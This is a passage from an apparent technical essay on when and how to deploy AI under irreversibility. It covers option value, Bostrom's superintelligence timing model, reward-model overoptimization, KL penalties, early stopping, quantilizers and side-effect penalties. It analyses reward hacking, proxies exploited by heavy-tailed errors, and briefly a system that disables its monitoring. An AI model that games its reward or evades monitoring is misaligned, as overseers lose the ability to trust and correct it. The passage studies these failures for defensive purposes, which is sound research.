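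The choice between full and restricted deployment is simpler, because learning never strengthens the case for an all-or-nothing step that nobody can undo. Epstein's proof of this holds whatever the person's attitude to risk. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, show why by writing the option value as the difference between two values of information:

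$$\text{option value} = I_{\text{restricted}} - I_{\text{full}}.$$

If nobody can undo full deployment, information that arrives afterwards is useless and $I_{\text{full}}$ is zero. Since $I_{\text{restricted}}$ can't be negative, learning can only favour restraint. In the running example, $I_{\text{restricted}}$ is 26. If reversal fails with probability $k$ and loses nothing when it succeeds, $I_{\text{full}}$ is $26(1-k)$ and the option value is $26k$.

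When the amount of deployment can vary, every level leaves something to decide, so both values can be positive and either can be larger. A company that serves 50 hospitals may gain more from learning how to fix its system than one that serves five. Hanemann's results for yes-or-no choices therefore need modifying when the amount of development can vary. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that learning favours restraint if information is worth more to people with more flexibility. It also finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but fails when people are unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

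Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, work out a case in which harm builds up with use. Society consumes a useful good, $c_1$ in the first period and $c_2$ in the second, that may turn out to be toxic. A fraction $\delta$ of the first period's consumption stays harmful, and the unknown toxicity is $\tilde{x}$, so second-period utility is

$$v\big(c_2 - \tilde{x}(\delta c_1 + c_2)\big).$$

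Better science has two opposing effects on how much society should consume now. People will be able to adjust their later consumption to the danger, so cutting back early matters less. But because they will consume more after good news, they will also face more risk later, and they may want to prepare for that by consuming less today. Gollier and colleagues show that better science favours early restraint only if

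$$-\frac{v'''}{v''} > 2\left(-\frac{v''}{v'}\right).$$

The left side is prudence, the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier. The term in brackets is absolute risk aversion. For utility functions with constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$, the condition is $\gamma < 1$. If $\gamma$ were 2, a society expecting better science would consume more of the suspect good now. The analysis hardly changes if later consumption can't be negative, meaning that nobody can take back what they have already consumed.

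This result assumes that harm is proportional to accumulated consumption, that total utility is the sum of utility in the two periods, and that research progresses regardless of how much people consume. An AI system that erodes a skill slightly with each use fits this model better than the running example does. The developer of such a system would need to consider how people feel about risk before treating upcoming research as a reason for restraint.

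### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

In climate policy, the cautious step is also irreversible. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for roughly a century, but money spent replacing coal plants is also hard to recover. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) compares the two effects. A society that expects to learn more might emit less today in case the damage is severe, or invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be unnecessary.

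Kolstad's companion article, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), put both kinds of irreversibility into a growth model. Accumulating greenhouse gases, the kind most people worry about, had no significant effect on how learning should change policy, while sunk investment had a small one.

In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Alistair and David Ulph found that Epstein's condition doesn't apply directly to climate change, because today's emissions themselves affect future welfare as well as limiting future choices. The practical implication, which they had already stated in the title of a 1994 discussion paper, is that irreversibility may not require lower current emissions.

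Gollier and colleagues explain why the irreversibility of emissions may matter little in these models. People can't emit a negative amount, but this restricts them only if they would later want to. If the worst plausible news would only make them cut emissions sharply, they will never reach the limit of zero, just as a planner who never runs short of farmland loses nothing by having paved some. Gollier and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would want negative emissions. That seems more likely now than it did in 2000, because plans to limit warming often include removing carbon dioxide from the air.

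In later climate models, the chance of a catastrophe rises with the amount of gas in the atmosphere. This strengthens the case for cutting emissions early, because a society that waits may cross a threshold before it knows where the threshold is. But the models still give different results on whether accumulated gas or sunk investment has the larger effect. An AI developer should therefore expect the case for waiting to depend on the size of the irreversible losses on each side, and on whether people could plausibly learn something that would make them want to reverse those losses.

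### What delay can lose for good

Doing nothing can be the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann consider a lake that is filling with nutrients from sewage. If the authority builds a treatment plant late, the water may recover without the trout returning, because another species has taken their place. Here the option value favours acting early, because the authority can shut down a treatment plant it turns out not to need but can't bring back the trout.

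The clearest permanent loss from delaying AI is lives. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Only the deaths that earlier deployment would have prevented count against delay, and for most systems there are few or none. But if a medical system would save 1,000 people a year, delaying it by a year means 1,000 people die who would otherwise have lived.

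A cautious developer can also lose its lead. Bostrom thinks a developer that is ahead can reasonably use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But a developer can use its lead only once, and Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months. If a less careful competitor catches up, the cautious developer may have given up its best chance to influence what happens next.

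Delay also postpones whatever protection better AI would give against other dangers, such as engineered diseases. In the meantime, people remain exposed to harm from existing AI systems. These are reasons to deploy only if the new system would reduce those dangers by more than it adds to them.

The chance to set good norms may not last either. If the first widely used system in hospitals comes with published test results and a way to withdraw it, buyers may expect the same from every later system. If a careless company releases that first system, the industry may settle on weaker standards that are hard to change. This is also a reason not to hurry, since a cautious developer that rushes could set the bad precedent itself.

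A pause can also be hard to undo. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or push work towards less scrupulous developers. If computer hardware kept improving during a pause, progress afterwards could be sudden, and people would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, but their possibility is a good reason to decide, before a pause begins, what would end it.

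### How long to delay superintelligence

Bostrom's paper asks when to launch superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people now alive count. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. Launching now therefore gives a higher life expectancy than never launching if the chance of failure $x$ satisfies

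$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

or $x$ is below about 97 per cent. At that limit, people would accept a 97 per cent chance of immediate death for a 3 per cent chance of a very long life. If success added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The more useful part of the paper compares launching now with launching later. Suppose the risk of failure starts at $p_0$ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate $r$. With yearly death rates of $m_0 = 1/40$ before a successful launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after it, the best delay in years is

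$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or zero if this is negative. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years for 50 per cent. At 5 per cent, it is best to launch immediately.

Under these assumptions, any worthwhile delay should end once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of safety work would then reduce the risk by just under 2 percentage points, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year. Many people would find a 19 per cent risk of extinction appalling, but accepting it follows directly from counting only the remaining years of people now alive.

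The answers also depend heavily on the assumptions. If people discount later years of life by 3 per cent a year, the best delay at an initial risk of 20 per cent rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. With the same discounting but no improvement in quality, the best delay is 142 years for an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 0.1 per cent a year. Nobody has measured how quickly safety work reduces the risk of a system that doesn't exist yet, so the formula is better for finding which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

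Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers build the system but before they deploy it, because they can study the system itself. In his example, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the system arrives in five years and the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. He concludes that people should often reach the capability quickly and deploy it slowly. This supports restricted deployment more than it supports slowing all research.

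The paper also considers developers who can learn how risky their system is. They run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. Testing increases expected utility in all eight scenarios, lengthening the average wait in four and shortening it in the other four. In one scenario, the average wait drops from 6.3 years to 4.2 because developers no longer have to delay systems that keep passing, although the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. As in Epstein's savings example, the prospect of learning can justify moving sooner.

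The strongest objection to these numbers is that they leave out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and doesn't claim his approach gives the right overall answer. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* still faults him for publishing this half of the analysis first, since policymakers may act on it. Haggstrom also argues that most people would never accept such a gamble for a longer life, and that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence. The argument for consent holds even if Bostrom's timing is right, because it concerns who may make the decision.

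In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality. Comparing only now with never does imply this if the chance of success was above about 3 per cent. Another reader objected that the calculation ignores much of what people care about, such as living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more complex ethical position. A third reader defended giving priority to existing people because people have fewer children than ever and political debate is almost entirely about those now alive. But this shows only that people give the distant future less weight, and even a small weight could change the result.

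If future people count as much as people alive today, a small improvement in how things turn out can outweigh years of delay. Suppose civilization could flourish for a billion years. Starting ten years late would lose one part in 100 million of that, so making the whole period 1 per cent better would gain a million times as much. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* showed that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

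Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studies the timing problem for humanity as a whole. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of survival by the same proportion as a year of other dangers would lower it. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, a safe launch would end them, and the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then about 29 years, by which time the AI risk is just under 1 per cent. Bostrom's assumptions gave eight months for the same system. The difference comes almost entirely from replacing the rate at which individuals die with the rate at which humanity might die out.

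This argument for delay depends on the improvement being real and lasting. Someone could have used it to oppose the industrial revolution, and it is far from obvious that people in 1750 would have learned anything useful by waiting. So a developer who appeals to the distant future still has to say what people would do with the extra time. If a deployment could affect only the next few years, a billion-year future and a 1,400-year life are irrelevant to it.

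### Adding a rival to the running example

For most deployments, a rival is a more immediate concern than extinction. In the running example, waiting to learn is worth 102 and full deployment now is worth 80. Suppose waiting creates a chance $q$ that a rival locks in an outcome worth −50 overall, while deploying now prevents this. Waiting is better as long as

$$(1-q) \times 102 - 50q > 80,$$

which means that $q$ must be below 22/152, or about 14 per cent. The limit can change a lot with the details of the threat, as this table shows.

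| Situation | Waiting is better if the rival's chance is below |
|---|---|
| Rival's outcome is worth −50 | 14% |
| Rival's outcome is worth 0 | 22% |
| Rival's outcome is worth −200 | 7% |
| Rival keeps a 10% chance even if the developer deploys now | 23% |
| Developer has enough warning to deploy first half the time | 25% |
| Waiting also loses benefits worth 10 for good | 8% |
| Chance that the developer's own values are wrong is 3% | 2% |

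A rival might succeed even if the developer deploys, so the fourth row counts only the extra chance that waiting creates. If a rival's chance of success is 20 per cent when the developer waits and 10 per cent when it deploys, waiting adds 10 percentage points. That is below the 14 per cent limit, so waiting is still better. A common mistake is to compare the full 20 per cent with the limit, which would lead the developer to deploy too soon.

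A warning helps because the developer can keep waiting until the threat becomes serious. The table assumes that a warned developer then deploys without knowing whether its system's values are right, which is worth 76, much less than 102 but far better than −50. A developer can therefore make waiting safer by spending money on monitoring rivals, as well as more informative by spending it on tests.

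In the last row, where the system is probably sound, learning adds only 3.8 to the value of the best plan, so even a small threat from a rival can cancel out that gain. Developers have an incentive to overestimate both their own system's soundness and their rivals' recklessness. Both mistakes make deploying now look better, so an outsider should check those two estimates first.

### Listing irreversibilities on both sides

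Before calculating anything, a developer should list the permanent losses from deploying and from waiting. For each loss on either side, the developer should record who would bear it, estimate how likely it is, and note whether some smaller step could prevent it. A partial list for a medical AI system might look like this.

| Choice | What may be lost for good | What might preserve it |
|---|---|---|
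| Deploy fully now | Staff who know the old procedure | Keep some of them practising it |
| Deploy fully now | Control of the model's weights | Host the model |
| Wait | Lives the system would have saved | Release its best-tested medical use alone |
| Wait | The developer's lead | Agree a joint pause with the nearest rival |
| Wait | The ability to resume | Give the pause an end date and conditions for renewal |

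The last column can matter more than the estimates. If hospitals can use the best-tested part of a system while the rest stays restricted, most of the lives at stake are no longer a reason against waiting.

A loss counts only if someone might later want to reverse the decision and be unable to. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, shows that people should start a policy on a smaller scale if they may be unable to cut it back later, and on a larger scale if they may be unable to expand it. If both could happen, the effect can go either way. He sets the initial scale by weighing its cost against the benefits in only the cases where people would keep that scale.

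For an AI developer, this means asking what it could learn later that would make it regret the choice in each entry, and whether it would learn this too late. Temporary losses, such as a year's revenue, still belong among the first-period benefits. The developer should also count each loss only once, since a life lost to delay and the benefit of having saved it are the same item.

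## Choosing how much optimization to allow

A developer who has restricted deployment still has to decide how hard the system should pursue its objective. Training it for longer, letting it search through more answers before choosing one, and letting it take a wider range of actions all increase its optimization power. Optimizing a slightly wrong objective can help at first and do harm later, so the developer needs a rough idea of how much optimization is most beneficial and, if it will be hard to reduce later, how far below that amount to stay.

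### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an extremely capable agent with a fixed proxy objective that scores outcomes. The agent knows what every available policy (a plan for how to act) would lead to, and picks the one with the highest score. The results don't cover objectives that score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

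They define catastrophe by comparing two agents that don't know what people want. One also knows nothing about the world, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there. It is useless but harmless, and its performance, $V_0$, is well above zero. The other knows the world thoroughly but maximizes an arbitrary objective, so it may rearrange everything in a way that suits nobody. Its average performance, $\bar V$, is close to zero. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V$ and $V_0$.

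Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy $\hat r$ must carry about the true reward $r^*$ if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{a}\, D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right).$$

Here $a$ is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the second agent's performance. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution $P$ differs from another, $Q$, and is defined as $\sum P \log (P/Q)$. Here it compares two weighted coins that land heads with the probabilities shown.

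A simple case shows where the $1/a$ comes from. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and the agent will be able to reach only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in the group it can reach. The designer must therefore supply enough information to ensure that the top-scoring outcome in each of the 1,000 groups is good.

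If the threshold is 0.5 and the other term is 0.01, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a developer relying on such choices alone would need billions of them.

This calculation assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Discovering that one outcome is good then reveals nothing about any other, however similar, so the designer needs separate information about each one. But real preferences about similar outcomes are related, and someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others.

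Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. The agent can generalize perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The formula stays the same, except that $a$ is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the cell. If that chance were one in 1,000, the requirement above would drop from 2.3 billion bits to about 2,300. They doubt that generalization would help this much, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In the extreme version they analyse, an agent that can't reach one outcome in a cell can't reach any of them, so grouping the outcomes doesn't help. But a broad goal is usually easier to achieve than a narrow one, because an agent that wants to keep the lights on, for example, can often find another way if the first one fails.

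Their estimate for a coding agent is also hard to accept as it stands. They treat an outcome as a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and suppose that a contingency plan would need millions or billions of such records. However, the theorem counts only the information needed to pick out some good outcome, which could be far less than a terabyte if a great many records are equally good. The theorem gives a clear reason why greater capability makes a fixed objective more dangerous, but it doesn't establish that a safe objective is unattainable.

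Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that a weaker optimizer can do well with very little information. Let $P_0$ be an even mixture of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing, and let $s(\pi)$ be the proxy score of policy $\pi$. An agent that maximizes $\lambda$ times its proxy score, minus its KL divergence from $P_0$, chooses policies with probability

$$P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda s(\pi)}.$$

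When the optimization pressure $\lambda$ is small, the true value rises by about $\lambda$ times the covariance between proxy score and true value across the starting policies. A little optimization therefore helps if the policies that score better also tend to be better. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ will give a true value above $V_0$, provided that some starting policies can turn out better than others. With full optimization and too few bits, performance falls below the safety threshold, and so below $V_0$.

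The law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and level of optimization exist. It doesn't show whether a developer's actual proxy is suitable, or how much optimization is too much. One has to look at experiments to find out.

### Where the benefits peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure the peak carefully in language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores, called "gold" scores, as the truth and used them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

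They measured optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning (RL), training changes the model itself. The gold scores followed these curves:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) &= d(\alpha - \beta d) \\
R_{\text{RL}}(d) &= d(\alpha - \beta \log d).
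\end{aligned}
$$

The best-of-$n$ and RL curves both rise, peak and fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The RL curve does so at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxy models and more data made the decline less severe. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance, though this result comes from only two model sizes. RL moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. These curves show only what happens when a proxy differs from the gold model. The judgements that train a real reward model can also differ from what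 people want, which is another important source of error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the problem occurs even without a separate reward model. It studies methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and measures quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The RL curve also fitted these results well. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

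The newest result concerns how far the data allows a developer to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing the best of many answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, and all the answers compared are relevant to the task, then

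$$\text{gain over the original model} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}}.$$

The square root appears because the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so they can't support more selection than choosing the best of $2M$. A developer should therefore let the KL budget $K$ grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling $K$ requires squaring that number, for example from 1,000 to a million.

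Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the best gold score rose very slowly with the amount of data. By their formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 should raise the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. The square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the variation. When the labels were noisy and the proxy was small, the plain logarithm fitted equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They located each peak by consulting the gold model, which a real developer doesn't have.

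The formula gives only an upper limit on how much optimization is useful. In the theoretical model, optimizing beyond the limit set by the data wastes effort but doesn't make the result worse. The model therefore doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, which most likely comes from proxies that are inaccurate on answers unlike those in their training data.

A developer can move the peak further out by collecting new judgements as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training over a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances covered in each stage sum to the total. Marklund and colleagues also recommend updating the objective as the agent works, because the designer can then focus on outcomes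 that have become possible.

The peak can also move without anyone intending it. Maier and colleagues point out that a widely used system changes its environment, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes. A curve measured before deployment may be out of date a year later.

### Penalizing distance from a base model

With a penalty for moving away from the original, or base, model $\pi_0$, the system maximizes

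$$E[\text{reward}] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It stopped the model at a smaller distance but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty (see "Estimating what a small value error costs"). For example, suppose the base model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. A new model that produces this answer once in 100,000 tries, and otherwise behaves like the base model, gains 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the base model is less than 0.0002, so the penalty is negligible. The answers are no better than before, because 99,999 out of 100,000 are unchanged. If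 there are even larger errors, and their probability keeps falling at the same rate as their size grows, the model can gain the same 10 points with an even smaller penalty.

This is impossible when errors are light-tailed. If rewards under the base model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average reward by 10 requires a divergence of at least 50.

Kwa and colleagues searched for text with extreme reward scores and found none that would raise the average reward much at a low KL divergence. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. But they tested only two fairly small open models, and the search might have missed text with higher scores. They also note that a disastrous policy with a low KL penalty can exist without training ever finding it. A developer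 can rule out this particular failure by capping the reward.

### Stopping early

A developer can stop training before the true reward falls without adding a penalty, but has to know when to stop without seeing the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat faces, and every reward function corresponds to a direction through it.

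Suppose the angle between the true and proxy directions is at most $\theta$. While training moves through the interior of the shape, it can head straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises as long as $\theta$ is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along it. If training is now moving at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy direction, the angle to the true direction could be as large as $\phi + \theta$. The true reward might fall once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when

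$$\cos\phi < \sin\theta.$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, as a fraction of the most that any direction could give. With $\theta$ at 10 degrees, the developer should stop training when this fraction falls below 17 per cent. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, the limit rises to 50 per cent, so a developer who trusts the proxy less should stop sooner.

Stopping can also lose true reward, because the rule guards against every true reward function within the angle and most of them would still be rising. For rewards of unit length that are exactly $\theta$ apart, Karwowski and colleagues bound the shortfall from the best possible policy:

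$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \text{diameter} - (\text{distance travelled})\cos\theta.$$

The diameter is the greatest distance between any two policies. The bound is tight only if the proxy is accurate and training goes a long way before stopping.

In small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. That is a large loss to accept when most cases had no such fall, so early stopping makes most sense when the developer couldn't undo one.

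If the developer sets $\theta$ too high, training only stops sooner than necessary, but setting it too low can be as bad as having no rule. Expert judgements of a sample of policies could help to estimate $\theta$, though a small sample may miss the errors that matter most.

Karwowski and colleagues also found that the decline was less severe in systems that gave little weight to the distant future. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* studies reward functions that give a means slight value for its own sake, and an example of this error shows why discounting the future can help. Suppose finishing a project is worth 100, and a flawed reward function adds 1 for every day of preparation. A system that discounts the future by less than 1 per cent a day will always score more by preparing for one more day, so it never finishes and achieves zero true value, the worst possible result here.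 A system that discounts by 2 per cent a day would finish at once. Limiting how far ahead a system plans is therefore another way to limit its optimization power, though it also makes the system worse at long projects.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantilizer that never looks for the single best action. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the main guarantee. If an action $x$ has a hidden cost $c(x) \ge 0$, then

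$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\, E_{\text{base}}[c],$$

because a quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. If people choose a disastrous action once in a million times, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent will choose it at most once in 10,000. A maximizer might choose it every time.

This is stricter than a KL penalty. In the heavy-tailed example above, the new model made a terrible answer 10 million times more likely, yet the KL penalty stayed close to zero because it averages over all answers. A quantilizer with $q$ at 1 per cent could make that answer at most 100 times more likely. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden harm achieves a higher proxy score.

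The guarantee weakens when a system acts many times. With a one-in-10,000 risk at each step, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent steps is about 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the people it learned from. A later post, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm, but it assumes the harms are independent.

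The right amount of optimization also depends on how good or bad the unmeasured effects could be. The post *when to use quantilization* argues that quantilizers are best when these effects can be very bad but not very good. If the possible loss has a known limit, full optimization may be better. If the effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, imitating the base distribution is the only approach that gives any guarantee, because a person's rare great successes might make up for rare disasters, and a quantilizer could discard the successes while keeping the disasters. The post suggests that broad autonomous work falls into this last case, which would rule out quantilizers for many of the systems developers most want to build.

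*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two more problems. Lowering $q$ may appear to improve performance right up to a sudden failure. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers. MIRI answered a similar worry by saying that a quantilizer wouldn't hand its work to a maximizer if doing so was very unlikely under the base distribution. That is less reassuring now that people routinely delegate work to AI agents, because a base distribution drawn from human behaviour would include such delegation.

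### When the level can rise but not fall

These methods limit optimization without considering what the developer might learn later. Suppose the true value of a system in each period, at optimization level $d$, is

$$v(d) = d(1 - bd).$$

This is Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ curve with $\alpha$ set to 1. The developer thinks $b$ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2 and will find out which after one period. The developer can raise the level later but not lower it, perhaps because customers have come to rely on the system's performance.

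If the developer knew $b$, the best level would be $d = 1/(2b)$, where the slope $1 - 2bd$ is zero. That is 10 if $b$ is 0.05 and 2.5 if it is 0.2. A developer who ignores the chance to learn uses the average, $b = 0.125$, and chooses $d = 4$, which gives an expected value of 2 per period.

Now let the second period count $w$ times as much as the first. If $b$ turns out to be 0.05, the developer will raise the level to 10 and get 5, whatever the starting level was. If $b$ turns out to be 0.2, the developer will want 2.5. Having started above that, the developer can only stay at $d$. Total expected value is therefore

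$$d - 0.125d^2 + w\left[\tfrac12 \times 5 + \tfrac12\,(d - 0.2d^2)\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1 - 0.25d + w(0.5 - 0.2d) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^* = \frac{1 + 0.5w}{0.25 + 0.2w}.$$

| Weight on the second period | Best starting level | Expected first-period value | First-period loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning ignored | 4 | 2.00 | None |
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.94 | 3% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 11% |
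| Approaching infinity | 2.5 | 1.72 | 14% |

The best level never falls below 2.5, however important the future is. At 2.5 the developer can still reach the right level in either case, so starting lower would reduce value now without any later benefit.

Restraint loses little first-period value here because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. Starting at $d$ instead of 4 loses a fraction $(1 - d/4)^2$ of that value, so starting 10 per cent below the peak loses only 1 per cent. When the future counts ten times as much, starting at 2.67 instead of 4 loses 0.22 in the first period but raises the total from 31 to 33.

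If the developer could lower the level freely, the best starting level would be 4, and the total would be 33.25. The option to correct is therefore worth 2.25 to a developer who would start at 4 even without it, but only 0.25 to one who would otherwise choose the best level for a system that can't be corrected. In this example, starting at a lower level achieves most of the gain that reversibility would have provided.

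The same formula covers partial reversibility. One can replace $w$ with $w \times m \times k$, where $m$ is the probability that the developer learns $b$ and $k$ is the probability that an attempt to lower the level fails. If the future counts ten times as much, the chance of learning $b$ is 50 per cent, and the chance that lowering fails is 20 per cent, the effective weight is 1 and the best starting level is 3.33.

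### What would change the answer

The 14 per cent limit is specific to these numbers. If $b$ had only a 10 per cent chance of being 0.2, a developer who ignored learning would choose 7.7. With a future that counts ten times as much, the best level would be 3.8, and the first-period loss would be 26 per cent. The loss is bigger when the bad case is unlikely because that case is then further from what the developer would otherwise do.

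An unknown worst case is a bigger problem. Suppose the developer adds a 1 per cent chance that $b$ is 5, and splits the rest evenly between 0.05 and 0.2. With the same weight on the future, the best starting level drops from 2.67 to 0.82, and restraint gives up about half of the first-period value. The lower limit is now 0.1, the best level if $b$ is 5. A developer who can't name any worst value of $b$ has no lower limit above zero. Maier and colleagues' case for a firm limit on optimization is strongest in this situation, though the example still doesn't show where to put that limit.

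The result also assumes that a little optimization helps in every case. Suppose instead that the true value in the bad case is $-0.5d$, so harm begins at once, while $b$ is still 0.05 in the good case. If the two cases are equally likely, a developer who ignores learning would choose a level of 5. With an equally weighted second period, the best starting level is zero, and waiting means giving up the whole first-period benefit. This is the case in Goldilocks' Law where higher proxy scores go with worse results from the start. A developer should check for it by having people compare a small sample of lightly optimized outputs with the original model's.

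A sudden drop would be harder to catch than a gradual decline, in which small losses warn of larger ones. A system that works well until it finds a way to disable its monitoring gives no such warning. The right starting level of optimization then depends on where the drop might be, and results at lower levels don't show where that is.

The advice would reverse if the level could fall later but not rise, as might happen if a regulator fixed the starting level as a permanent maximum. In the original example with equal weights, the best starting level would be 5 instead of 3.33, because the developer would want room to benefit if $b$ turned out to be low.

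The developer may also learn less at a low level of optimization. The two original cases differ in value by $0.15d^2$, which is 0.94 at a level of 2.5 but only 0.04 at a level of 0.5. If measurements are noisy, a developer who starts very cautiously could be unable to tell the cases apart, and would then give up value without getting the information that was meant to justify the caution.

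## Designing systems that preserve options and accept correction

A limit on optimization doesn't distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, so even a weakly optimized system might delete the only copy of a file. A developer can also try to make the system favour reversibility, either by penalizing it for closing off options or by giving it a reason to let people overrule it. Both ideas can be expressed mathematically and compared with the value of waiting to learn.

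### Penalizing lost options

Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its way. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty for disturbing the world. At each step the robot receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

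where $r$ is the reward for its task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after its action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with, and $d$ measures the damage. The weight $\beta$ lets the robot break eggs when the reward for an omelette is large enough, while stopping it from breaking a vase to save a step.

Their measure of damage, relative reachability, is

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

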